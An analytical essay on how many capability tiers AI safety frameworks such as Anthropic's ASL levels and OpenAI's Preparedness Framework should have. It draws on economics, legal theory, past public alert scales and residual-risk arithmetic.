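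So the medium tier served a purpose, and a less specific standard replaced it. It is hard to know how much this changed in practice, because staff also had to use their judgment to decide whether safeguards had brought a model down to medium.

The lower tiers could also give early warning. A model that moves from Low to Medium in biology is not yet too dangerous to release, but people outside the company can see that it is partway to High. With only two thresholds, a model just below High is in the same unnamed group as one far below it.

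OpenAI has other ways to warn its own staff. Its automated tests have preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and staff start work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross one. OpenAI also promised to publish its capability evaluations for major releases, although it may redact or summarise them. A specialist could use these results to see that a model is close to High, but a named tier was much easier for everyone else to follow.

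An early warning is more useful if somebody has to act on it. When a model reached Anthropic's checkpoint for autonomy, staff had to do more testing and prepare safeguards sooner. OpenAI similarly described its High threshold for self-improvement as an earlier milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work it would need at Critical. In version 3.4, Anthropic also suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI's low and medium tiers gave some warning, but the company had not attached any new duties to them.

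### How the two companies compare

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, although they had started with different schemes. Both have a lower threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and a higher one for models that help create new kinds. Anthropic's higher threshold applies when a model helps a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI's applies when a model enables an expert to create a new kind of weapon, or does the whole job alone.

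This agreement may come partly from borrowing. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

The companies agree less about AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. A fivefold speed-up is clearly a higher bar than a twofold one, though the two measures are not identical. Each company also has an alternative test, based on whether AI can do the work of its researchers.

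OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, and Anthropic has none. Anthropic's older policy kept cyber operations under assessment but did not make them a formal category. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 removed the references to them without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyber operations were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. In September 2026, OpenAI put a model in its top tier because of the model's hacking ability.

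### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In 2025 OpenAI had defined Critical but had not worked out the safeguards for it, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out this gap. OpenAI said at the time that it had no models at Critical and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model, Astra, had reached Critical for cybersecurity. The post included a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, but still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI was therefore setting out safeguards for its top tier in a post about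 one model while it was still revising the general rules.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by the end of November 2026, and it was still using the old tier names that month. It rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical for cybersecurity and the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber as High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Some of OpenAI's newer rules don't depend on these tiers. In November, OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The stages limit who can use a model and what it can access, so OpenAI could combine them with any number of capability tiers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.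 These resemble the arguments Anthropic now recommends in place of lists.

OpenAI may also want a scale that covers whole models. The first limit on superintelligence that its leaders proposed would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better predictions. It measures general ability rather than skill at biology or hacking, so a threshold based on it would apply to the whole model, as Anthropic's levels did in 2023.

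## How many tiers should a scheme have?

A tier is useful only if something changes when a model enters it, which was not true of OpenAI's "low" and "medium". A scheme should therefore have no more tiers than the developer has distinct responses. The best number of tiers also depends on how finely anyone can measure capability and how much effort it takes to argue about models near a boundary.

### How many bundles of safeguards exist

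Suppose a developer has three sets of safeguards: ordinary release, release with strong filters and hardened security, and access for vetted customers only. Two thresholds are enough to decide which set applies to a model. A third would add nothing unless it triggered a separate requirement, such as the extra testing Anthropic once required at its checkpoint for autonomy.

The highest tiers may require safeguards that a developer cannot build. Anthropic cites a RAND report on the security standard SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that it would need help from national security agencies. A tier that required SL5 today would in practice force a developer to stop. Anthropic could have defined its ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it decided that this would undermine the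 intent of the policy.

Some safeguards can vary by degrees, so tiers may not always be necessary. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares a smooth legal rule to a dimmer switch, where a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output. He argues that the law has to draw lines but need not attach dramatic effects to them, since courts could give people who barely cross into criminality correspondingly light sentences. A developer could likewise make its filters slightly stricter for a slightly more capable model. But it can't publish the weights by degrees, and moving them to an isolated network is a large, one-off job. A scheme could use tiers for these big steps and adjust the filters gradually in between.

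### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose models are spread evenly along a scale of true capability from 0 to 1, and a scheme divides the scale into n equal tiers. Every model in a tier gets the safeguards that suit a model in the middle of it, so models near the bottom get more protection than they need and models near the top get less.

One measure of this mismatch is the average squared distance between each model and the middle of its tier. Squaring makes large gaps count for more. If models are spread evenly across a tier, this average is one-twelfth of the square of the tier's width. With n tiers, each is 1/n wide, so the mean squared mismatch is 1/(12n²). Doubling the number of tiers cuts it to a quarter.

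Now suppose test scores differ from true capability by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model exactly on a boundary has an even chance of being placed on the wrong side. The chance falls to 16 percent at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary and to 2 percent at 0.2. Adding up these chances on both sides of the boundary gives about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so a two-tier scheme, which has one internal boundary, misclassifies about 8 percent of all models. A four-tier scheme has three internal boundaries and misclassifies about 24 percent.

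| Tiers | Mismatch with perfect tests | Share of models in the wrong tier | Mismatch with imperfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 8% | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 24% | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 49% | 0.010 |

With eight tiers, about half the models are in the wrong tier, but their safeguards still fit slightly better on average than with four. Most mistakes put a model in a neighbouring tier, which is so similar to the right one that the mistake does little harm. A high rate of misclassification is therefore a weak argument against having many tiers if all that matters is fit.

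This argument is stronger if each mistake does a fixed amount of harm, however narrow the tiers are. For example, a developer may have to argue with a regulator, withdraw a product or reverse a public announcement. Suppose this harm is equivalent to a squared mismatch of 0.1, which means safeguards that are wrong by about a third of the scale. The best number of tiers is then three. Halving the measurement error makes four almost as good.

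Each developer releases a series of increasingly capable models, so real models are not spread evenly. But if a developer's models improve steadily from 0 to 1, the 8 percent for each boundary can be read as the share of that progress during which its latest model is in the wrong tier.

### When a wrong "safe" is worse than a wrong "dangerous"

The illustration so far treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But if a test wrongly puts a dangerous model in the safe tier, people may die, while the opposite mistake might frustrate some biologists whose questions a filter blocks. A scheme can allow for this difference with a safety buffer, applying the stronger safeguards once a score comes within a set distance below the threshold.

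If wrongly calling a model safe is nine times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous, the stronger safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds one in ten. In a two-tier scheme with its threshold at 0.5, this means applying them from a score of about 0.37, which leaves a buffer below the threshold. Without the buffer, the scheme wrongly calls 4 percent of all models safe and another 4 percent dangerous. With it, the scheme wrongly calls about 0.5 percent safe and about 13 percent dangerous.

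Buffers work poorly when tiers are narrow. In a four-tier scheme, a buffer of 0.13 covers half of the tier below each threshold, and almost 40 percent of models get safeguards meant for a higher tier. If the buffer were as wide as the tier, almost no model would get that tier's own safeguards.

Because underprotecting a model is worse than overprotecting it, a cautious developer would also set each tier's safeguards for the most capable model in the tier instead of the one in the middle. With perfect tests, no model would be underprotected, but safeguards would be too strong by half a tier's width on average. That is a quarter of the scale with two tiers and an eighth with four, so this kind of caution favours more tiers.

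### Why economists often favour coarse schemes

Economists have shown more generally that the first few divisions bring much of the benefit. McAfee's *Coarse Matching* starts from California's rolling blackouts, which cut off almost all customers in turn, however much they needed the power. An ideal scheme would rank every customer by need. A utility with just two classes, high priority and low priority, would get 75 percent of the gain from that ranking if customers' needs and the reliability of supply are both spread evenly. This matches the illustration above, where going from one tier to two removes three quarters of the mismatch.

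Two classes capture at least half of the gain under a wider set of conditions, roughly that the distributions have no very long tails. McAfee also notes an earlier finding that the loss from using n classes shrinks in proportion to 1/n². *Generalized coarse matching* (Shao, 2016) derives upper bounds of this form for a broader range of matching problems.

McAfee's exception is important for AI. When a few cases are far more extreme than the rest, a single boundary may capture almost none of the gain, because it groups the middle cases with either the bottom or the extreme ones. If a few AI models could cause harm on an entirely different scale from the others, it would be better to place the thresholds where the harm rises steeply than to make the tiers equal, even if that leaves one very wide tier at the bottom.

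The public can also learn more from coarse grades than from exact ones if participation is voluntary. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, modelled a certifier that wants consumers to know as much as possible about product quality. Applying for a certificate takes time and effort, so a mediocre firm has little reason to apply if an exact grade would show that it is mediocre. Under pass-fail grading, it gets the same "pass" as much better firms, so it applies, and consumers at least learn that it is above the cut-off.

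In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's simplest case, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If certification costs the equivalent of 0.4 on that scale, only firms above 0.8 apply for an exact grade, while every firm above 0.5 applies under pass-fail. Consumers' mean squared error in estimating quality is about 0.043 with exact grades and 0.021 with pass-fail. But when certification is cheap, exact grades inform consumers better. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also found that only five of the 174 voluntary environmental labels they looked at gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels they found were finely graded.

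Most frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, so companies may have been more willing to publish a broad tier than an exact score for every danger. The parallel with certification is imperfect because firms want a good certificate, whereas a high safety tier brings extra duties. A law requiring companies to report would weaken this reason for broad tiers, and regulators could ask for the underlying scores even if there were only two or three sets of safeguards.

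Another argument for coarse grades is that they can increase effort. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, showed that students who care mainly about their rank in class often work harder for letter grades than for exact marks. This effect might be useful in a scheme that grades how well companies protect their models, but it would be bad in one that grades how dangerous the models are.

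### What it costs to write and apply a boundary

Legal theorists distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave much of that to whoever judges the case. "Models that pass this test need these filters" is a rule, and "safeguards must sufficiently minimize severe harm" is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to act as the lawmaker intended if they can find out cheaply what a rule requires. A company that knows a year ahead which safeguards the next tier requires can start building them.

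Kaplow separates the amount of detail from the choice between a rule and a standard, since either can be simple or complex. In *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*, Kaplow (1995) explains that complex rules control behaviour better because they distinguish more cases, but they are harder to understand and apply, and some people will not bother to learn them. Each extra tier adds this kind of complexity to a scheme. A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, so a tier that takes work to define may affect very few decisions. Anthropic had to clarify its single threshold for AI research twice within five months, and it would have had more definitions to fix if its scheme had contained several such thresholds.

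Replacing thresholds with a standard creates other problems. A later economics paper, also called *Rules versus Standards*, points out that under a standard, a regulator will try to learn what compliance costs each firm. A large firm then has an incentive to do less than it should now to get easier regulation later, which is a concern in an industry with so few leading companies. But Almendares and Gilbert (2025), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that a standard can increase compliance by making it harder to tell how much the state can enforce. That advantage depends on state enforcement, so it does little for a tiered scheme that a company enforces on itself.

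### Behaviour near a sharp line

Tax authorities have good data on how people respond to thresholds. A tax notch is an income level at which the whole tax bill jumps, so someone just above it can take home less than someone just below. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied notches in Pakistan's tax records. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, describes how notches leave too many people just below the line and too few just above it.

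Kleven and Waseem nevertheless found that most taxpayers who would have been better off earning less did not respond to the incentive. They attributed this to frictions, meaning obstacles to adjusting one's income. The bunching was still large and sharp, and they concluded that notches are an inefficient way to tax.

An AI developer can't adjust a model's capability as precisely as a self-employed person can adjust reported income, but it may be able to keep the measured capability below a threshold, because it often chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model during them and interprets the results. Williams and Freund raise the same incentive when they worry that Anthropic's old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. The incentive is stronger when crossing a threshold requires a larger increase in safeguards. Splitting one large increase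 into three small ones weakens the incentive at each threshold, but it also creates two more thresholds to argue about.

Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, notes that a small measurement error can have large consequences at a sharp cut-off, while people are tempted to push a vaguer boundary slightly in their favor. The usual remedy is to split categories more finely. Fennell thinks lumping is sometimes better, because people have less reason to manipulate a category if belonging to it brings both advantages and disadvantages. An AI law might, for example, require stronger safeguards at a higher tier but also give companies that install them some protection from lawsuits. A company would then have less to gain from staying below that tier.

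### Would a different number of tiers have helped Anthropic?

Anthropic found levels set in advance to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, for example, it described a "zone of ambiguity" where quick tests could establish neither low nor high risk.

Better evidence was slow to arrive. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study of practical laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. These studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Kolber makes a similar complaint about criminal law in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, where jurors must decide what counts as extreme recklessness with little of the information they would need to draw the line sensibly.

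More tiers would not have made the tests any clearer. In the illustration, a score must be at least 0.16 from a boundary to show with 95 percent confidence which side the model is on. With two tiers, that leaves about a third of the scale in doubt. With four tiers, the doubtful zones overlap and cover about 83 percent of the scale, including all of the two middle tiers. An extra tier with less demanding safeguards could still have helped, because Anthropic could have adopted them while it waited for better evidence. Uncertainty itself would have to trigger that tier, for example when the quick tests no longer rule out serious help with a weapon.

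Having fewer tiers would have helped only if Anthropic had removed the boundary that was in doubt. It could have done this by giving ASL-3 protections to every new frontier model, whatever the biology tests showed. Anthropic says it put those protections in place at reasonable cost, so this is a realistic option for a company of its size, although it would burden developers of weaker models for little benefit. The same approach would not work at the next boundary up, because Anthropic doubts that any company could meet the requirements there alone.

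A buffer deals with the problem most directly, and Anthropic in effect used one when it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. But its width is hard to set. The width of 0.13 in the illustration depends on knowing that the standard deviation of the error is 0.1, and nobody has a comparable figure for tests of biological risk. Anthropic abandoned its planned sixfold margin in 2024 for much the same reason. It replaced the margin with a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold. This works as a buffer with no fixed width, because the safeguards apply sooner when the tests can establish less. A buffer also has to allow for progress during the study, so a year-long trial needs a wider one than an afternoon's test.

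With a buffer, Anthropic could decide what to do with its own models without settling whether they were dangerous. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but it says its internal uncertainty made for a weak public case. A developer can fairly easily justify filters to customers on the grounds that a danger cannot be excluded. Using the same evidence to persuade competitors to stop training would be much harder, and a buffer below a halt threshold would mean asking them to stop before anyone could show that the threshold had been reached.

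## Why were some public alert scales redesigned or dropped?

Graded public alert scales have been in use for longer than graded schemes in AI policy. The United States dropped its colour-coded terrorism alerts after nine years. Britain and the World Health Organization cut the number of tiers in theirs, astronomers reworded a scale for asteroids, and US weather forecasters are trying to remove one of their three main alert terms. Only some of the faults in these scales are relevant to AI, because AI companies rate their own products, while the publishers of alert scales rate dangers they do not control.

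### Five colours, two of them never used

The US government launched the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five colour-coded levels and started at yellow. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) list gives every later change, so readers can calculate how long each colour was in force.

| Colour | Official meaning | Whole country | Particular sectors |
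|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Never | Never |
| Blue | Guarded | Never | Never |
| Yellow | Elevated | All but 93 days | The usual level |
| Orange | High | Five periods of 10 to 30 days, 93 days in all | Finance in three areas, 101 days in 2004; mass transit, 36 days in 2005; aviation, from August 2006 |
| Red | Severe | Never | Flights from the UK, three days in August 2006 |

*Color Bind* (2007), a peer-reviewed article by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, traced the system's failure to its design. The presidential directive that created the colour levels did not explain what evidence would justify orange or red, although an earlier federal plan had given detailed criteria for its own alert levels. The directive also defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity. Orange could therefore mean a small attack that was likely or a terrible one that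 was unlikely, and the American Psychological Association advised the government to separate probability from gravity.

The designers had meant to settle the responses to each colour later. Agencies and local officials had a year to write protocols, but they had more pressing work and never did. The federal government could not order states or companies to act, so it depended on them to trust its alerts. In polls from 2003, 73 percent of people could name the current level, but only 9 percent had changed their daily routine because of an alert.

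Trust fell further when people suspected political motives. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the Bush administration lowered the alert level in February 2003 so that it would have room to raise it again when the Iraq war began. An anonymous official told reporters that the aim was to avoid going to red, which would have meant shutting public facilities and might have caused panic. DHS's list instead attributes the change to different intelligence and the end of a period of concern around the Hajj. By August 2004, 40 percent of Americans believed that politics at least partly explained the alerts.

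The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records a task force's finding that the colour-coded alerts had worked "reasonably well" for emergency services but poorly for the public. Shapiro and Cohen were less positive about how well the alerts had worked for emergency services. In Phoenix, for example, police officers worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones. Both accounts may be right, since a police chief could understand an orange alert and still decide that it did not justify the overtime.

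### A level that did not come down, and a replacement that rarely went up

The task force also found that there was not always a system for lowering the alert level after it had been raised. In the clearest case, DHS moved all commercial flights to orange in August 2006, after British authorities disrupted a plot against transatlantic flights. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows the airline sector still at orange more than four years later.

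Task force members split evenly over whether to keep colours or any other gradation. If DHS kept the colours, members wanted three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state and alerts aimed at particular places or industries. Officials would have to justify keeping a level raised, and every public alert would include advice on what to do.

In 2011, DHS replaced its colour-coded scale with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which had two kinds of alert. According to FedScoop's *DHS will update terror alert system, to lower bar on warnings*, an alert required "credible, specific" intelligence of an imminent threat. By December 2015, DHS had not issued one, despite several attacks in the country, including a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, that month. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson admitted that the trigger was "a pretty high bar".

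DHS said that no threat had reached the required level. That may be true, but a rule that depends on specific intelligence can't warn people about a plot nobody has discovered. DHS then added a third, lower tier, called a Bulletin, for general trends. Cohen, who had helped run the system, disputed that it had gone unused in *Jeh Johnson wrong on DHS terror alert system*. He argued that it was a whole process for sharing information, not just a formal alert.

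There is little evidence that the replacement did better. In a Stanford thesis, Grossman (2015) concluded that neither system had effectively protected or reassured the public. The Bulletin allowed DHS to issue an advisory when it had no specific threat to report, and DHS issued one in June 2025 after US and Israeli strikes on Iran. But HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article, criticized DHS for issuing nothing by the second day of a larger operation against Iran in March 2026. The system's website had a notice that a lapse in federal funding had stopped updates.

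Shapiro and Cohen point out that terrorism alerts are hard to evaluate. When no attack follows, the public can't tell whether the alert prevented one or was a false alarm.

### British threat levels that changed without changing anything

Britain introduced seven secret threat levels in June 2003, from "negligible" to "critical". Officials used them when making security decisions. The four highest levels all indicated a significant threat, because users had wanted more detail at the top of the scale. "Severe" had two versions, depending on whether there was extra information about the nature of the threat.

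On 26 May 2005, the government's terrorism analysts lowered the national level from "severe (general)" to "substantial". Six weeks later, on 7 July, suicide bombers attacked London's transport network. The analysts' report had warned that an attack "might well be mounted without warning", but after someone leaked it to the *New York Times*, the media speculated that the agencies had thought there was no danger.

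The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006), a group of British parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, found that lowering the national level had probably made no difference to the chances of preventing the attack. Transport security followed separate ratings for each sector, which had not changed, and nobody had told the transport companies about the new national level. The Committee questioned "the usefulness of a system" in which levels could change "with little or no practical effect".

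The Committee also found that the level did not quite match its definition. "Substantial" was supposed to mean that terrorists had both the capability and the current intent to attack, but the analysts had written that they knew of no such group. They had chosen the level anyway because there was so much worrying activity. The Committee wanted a standard way to show how much the intelligence might be missing, so that nobody would assume a lack of evidence meant there was no danger.

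The *alert states*, which determined the security measures at a site, were separate from the threat levels. Different parts of government and industry had their own versions. Government buildings, for example, used "black", "black special", "amber" and "red". The head of the Security Service told the Committee that these schemes had confused officials, ministers and companies.

In July 2006, the UK government cut the number of threat levels from seven to five and announced that it would publish the national level. *Threat Levels* (2006) defines each level by the likelihood of an attack, from "unlikely" to "expected imminently", and leaves out the damage an attack could do. It also links the levels to three standard responses: normal security for "low" and "moderate", heightened security for "substantial" and "severe", and exceptional measures for "critical". Local vulnerability and the risk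 to a particular site affect the response but not the threat level.

This is much clearer than the American colours, although crossing two of the four boundaries between levels still does not change the response. A change in the national level also would not necessarily change the response in any one sector, which was the Committee's original complaint. The government could reasonably reply that the national level was now meant to inform the public and required no specific action from them.

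### Pandemic phases that left out severity

WHO had six phases of pandemic alert in 2009. According to Medical Xpress' *How WHO measures a pandemic* (2009), phase 3 meant that an animal flu virus had caused occasional human cases or small clusters but did not spread easily, and phase 4 meant that it could cause sustained outbreaks. The highest phases depended on how widely the virus had spread geographically, not on how ill it made people.

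WHO had revised the phases that same year to base them on things it could observe. It said phases 4 to 6 would "clearly signal the need for response", according to GMA News' *WHO Pandemic Phases*. Then a new H1N1 flu virus spread around the world, and in June WHO declared phase 6, the top of the scale. Most cases were mild, so people who expected phase 6 to mean a deadly disease thought WHO had exaggerated.

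WHO made this worse in 2009 by removing the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website's description of a pandemic. The Council of Europe later cited the edit as evidence that WHO had changed its definition so that it could declare a pandemic without showing that the disease was severe.

Medical Xpress (2013) reported that a review committee asked WHO in 2011 to simplify its pandemic phases and assess severity as well. WHO cut the six phases to four in 2013: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* explains that the global phases are no longer linked to action within countries. Each country should respond to the actual severity of the disease, which it assesses for itself.

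WHO was sensible to remove the link between phases and actions, even though the lack of such a link was a fault in the American system. A country cannot decide what to do from a single global phase, because the virus may be everywhere in one country and absent from its neighbour. The change moved the decision to people with better information, but it also made the phases less important. There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so the new arrangement is untested.

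### An asteroid scale that has lasted

The Torino scale rates the danger from a newly discovered asteroid or comet from 0 to 10, and astronomers have used it since 1999. It combines the chance of a collision with the damage one would cause. At levels 9 and 10 a collision is certain, and it would cause regional devastation at level 9 and a global climatic catastrophe at level 10.

The original impact risk scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". But an object's first rating relies on only a few observations, and more tracking usually rules out a collision. According to Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. Richard Binzel, who created the scale, told MIT News that critics thought it was scaring people, "the opposite of what was intended".

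In 2005, astronomers changed the description of levels 2 to 4 on the Torino scale for asteroid and comet impacts to "meriting attention by astronomers". They added that further observations would probably reduce the rating to zero. Under the new wording, an object merits public attention only if it has more than a 1 percent chance of a regionally damaging impact within a decade. The numbers, colours and calculations stayed the same.

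The Torino scale is therefore an exception to the advice that a scale should not mix severity and probability. It works because astronomers can calculate both from an object's orbit and estimated size, so two teams with the same data should reach the same rating. American officials had no such calculation for choosing between yellow and orange terrorism alerts. Astronomers also routinely lower Torino ratings as data arrive. Terrorism alerts are harder to run, though, because almost all Torino ratings have required only more telescope observations.

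### Taking a word out of weather alerts

The US National Weather Service issues a *watch* when people should prepare for a possible serious hazard, a *warning* when the hazard is imminent or already happening, and an *advisory* for less serious hazards. The three terms therefore reflect both certainty and severity, but people could easily read them as levels on a single scale. The agency's research found that people often confused "advisory" with "watch".

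The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Proposal* would keep watches and warnings but replace advisories with plain descriptions. A winter weather advisory might become "Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM". People would still get the information without having to learn a third term.

The National Weather Service reported that 55 percent of about 80,000 public survey respondents agreed with the proposal to issue messages without the word "advisory", as did 77 percent of 747 forecasters. The agency thought some people had misread the question as a plan to end all alerts. In webinars for the agency's partners, 86 percent agreed with the proposal, but most participants also worried that people might pay less attention to the new messages. These results show support for the proposal, but they don't show whether people would understand or act on the new messages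 better.

The National Weather Service decided in 2020 to move its advisories and special weather statements to plain language, then delayed the change to 2024 at the earliest and later to 2025. *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* still described it as a transition in April 2026. Even a confusing term is hard to remove once forecasters, software and emergency plans depend on it.

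### Which faults could an AI scheme have?

| Fault | Where it occurred | Could it affect an AI developer's ladder? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers that nobody uses | US colours | Yes |
| Tiers with no action attached | US colours, UK threat levels | Yes, but a developer can avoid it more easily |
| A level that rises and does not come down | US colours | Yes, mainly for precautionary ratings |
| One scale for severity and probability | US colours | Yes |
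| A trigger that needs evidence nobody is likely to have | The US replacement system | Yes |
| A rating that depends on the cost of the next tier | US colours, by one account | Yes |
| Public alarm, confusion or indifference | Every scale here to some extent | Mostly when it addresses the public |

An unused tier at the top of a scale may only mean that nothing so dangerous has happened yet. Unused tiers at the bottom are a bigger problem, because the middle tier becomes normal and its name loses its meaning. Americans were told for years that their risk was "elevated", but the alert never dropped to a lower level. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by removing its two lowest tiers, but it could still arise if every new frontier model is rated "High".

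AI developers can attach actions to tiers more easily than the US government could. The government had to persuade thousands of police forces and companies to respond, whereas a developer controls its own filters and security. It can specify these for each tier in advance, as France and Spain did for each level in their terrorism plans. This advantage would shrink if a regulator announced the tier and left each company to choose its response.

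A terrorist threat may recede when police arrest the plotters, but a model keeps its abilities, so its tier should normally stay the same. The 2009 task force wanted officials to justify keeping a level raised. For AI, it makes more sense to require justification for lowering a tier, since wrongly calling a model safe is the worse mistake. There should still be a way to lower a precautionary rating, because staff may be more willing to raise the tier if they know that better tests could reverse the decision.

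Precautionary ratings also mix severity and probability again. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out a danger, the label did not distinguish its models from ones that were definitely dangerous. A developer could publish its confidence alongside the tier, much as the British committee wanted for intelligence. A single score combining severity and probability would be mostly guesswork, because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe the way astronomers calculate the chance of a collision.

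The American replacement system shows why thresholds that require proof of danger are risky. A developer may be no more able to get conclusive evidence about biological weapons before release than DHS was to learn about every plot. If the anonymous official was right about February 2003, the government changed the rating to avoid the consequences of the tier above. An AI company would have a similar motive under a scheme whose top tier requires a shutdown.

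Public alarm is less of a concern when a developer's own staff use the scale, because they can read the definitions and ask what they mean. But the British officials mixed up their alert schemes despite their expertise. They had to work with several overlapping scales at once, as do staff at an AI company that rates each danger separately and also uses security levels and release stages.

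## What does a ladder say about the risk it accepts below the top?

A developer that releases a model with the safeguards for its tier is claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic made this claim openly in May 2025, when it wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the safeguards for each threshold should reduce risk to "acceptable levels". It had weighed the risks of frontier models against their benefits and believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. But it didn't quantify "acceptable" when it defined the thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether a model at ASL-3 should be as safe as one at ASL-2, or only safe enough for its benefits to outweigh its risks.

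### What remains after the safeguards

For a single model, the yearly risk that somebody misuses it to cause a catastrophe is roughly

residual risk = *p* × *f*

where *p* is the chance of an attempt that would succeed if nothing stood in its way, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying the result by the severity of the harm, such as the number of deaths, gives the average harm per year. More capable models raise *p*, because more people can do serious damage with them.

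In an invented example, each new tier of capability makes such an attempt ten times as likely. The lowest tier has no safeguards. With each step up, one developer's safeguards fail a tenth as often as at the tier below, and another's fail a third as often.

| Tier | Yearly chance of a workable attempt | Residual risk, failures cut tenfold per tier | Residual risk, failures cut threefold per tier |
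|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 4 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 270 |

On the first ladder, the risk stays steady from tier to tier. On the second, it is 37 times as high at the top as at the bottom, even though the developer strengthened its safeguards at every tier and may have kept every promise in its policy. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, average deaths rise from one a year to 37.

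Severity can also rise. OpenAI set its Critical threshold for biology on the grounds that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. If an attack with a tier-4 model would kill a million people instead of 10,000, the average toll on the first ladder rises from one death a year to 100, even with the same chance of a successful attack.

Real ladders don't specify how much *f* must fall. Anthropic described its security standards by the kind of thief they should stop: opportunistic attackers at ASL-2, non-state groups at ASL-3 and states at ASL-4. Each standard is clearly harder to meet than the one before, but the descriptions don't show whether the improvement is closer to threefold or tenfold.

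Developers also combine safeguards, which makes *f* harder to work out. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that the others can help if one fails. If two filters each miss 10 percent of attempts, and their failures are unrelated, 1 percent of attempts get past both. But if a single trick defeats both filters in 5 percent of attempts, the combined failure rate is more than five times as high.

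### How the risk adds up

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 applies to each model, so the total risk grows with the number of models in service. If five developers each have four tier-4 models in service, the chance of at least one catastrophe on the first ladder is about 0.2 percent a year and 2 percent over ten years. On the second, it is about 7 percent a year and 52 percent over ten years.

This calculation assumes that every model attracts its own attackers. If the same few groups would attempt an attack whichever models were on sale, extra models would not add attempts, but the groups could choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Excellent filters at four developers might then barely reduce the total risk if a fifth developer had poor ones.

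Either way, limiting the risk from each model does not limit the total risk from all models. If the public would accept a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from those 20 models, and the risks add up, each model's share is 1 in 200,000. A company ladder covers only that company's models, so nobody is responsible for dividing up the total.

### Scoring a model before and after safeguards

OpenAI's first framework tried to measure residual risk directly by running the same tests on a model without its safeguards and then with them. The score without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights, and the score with safeguards had to be "medium" or below before release.

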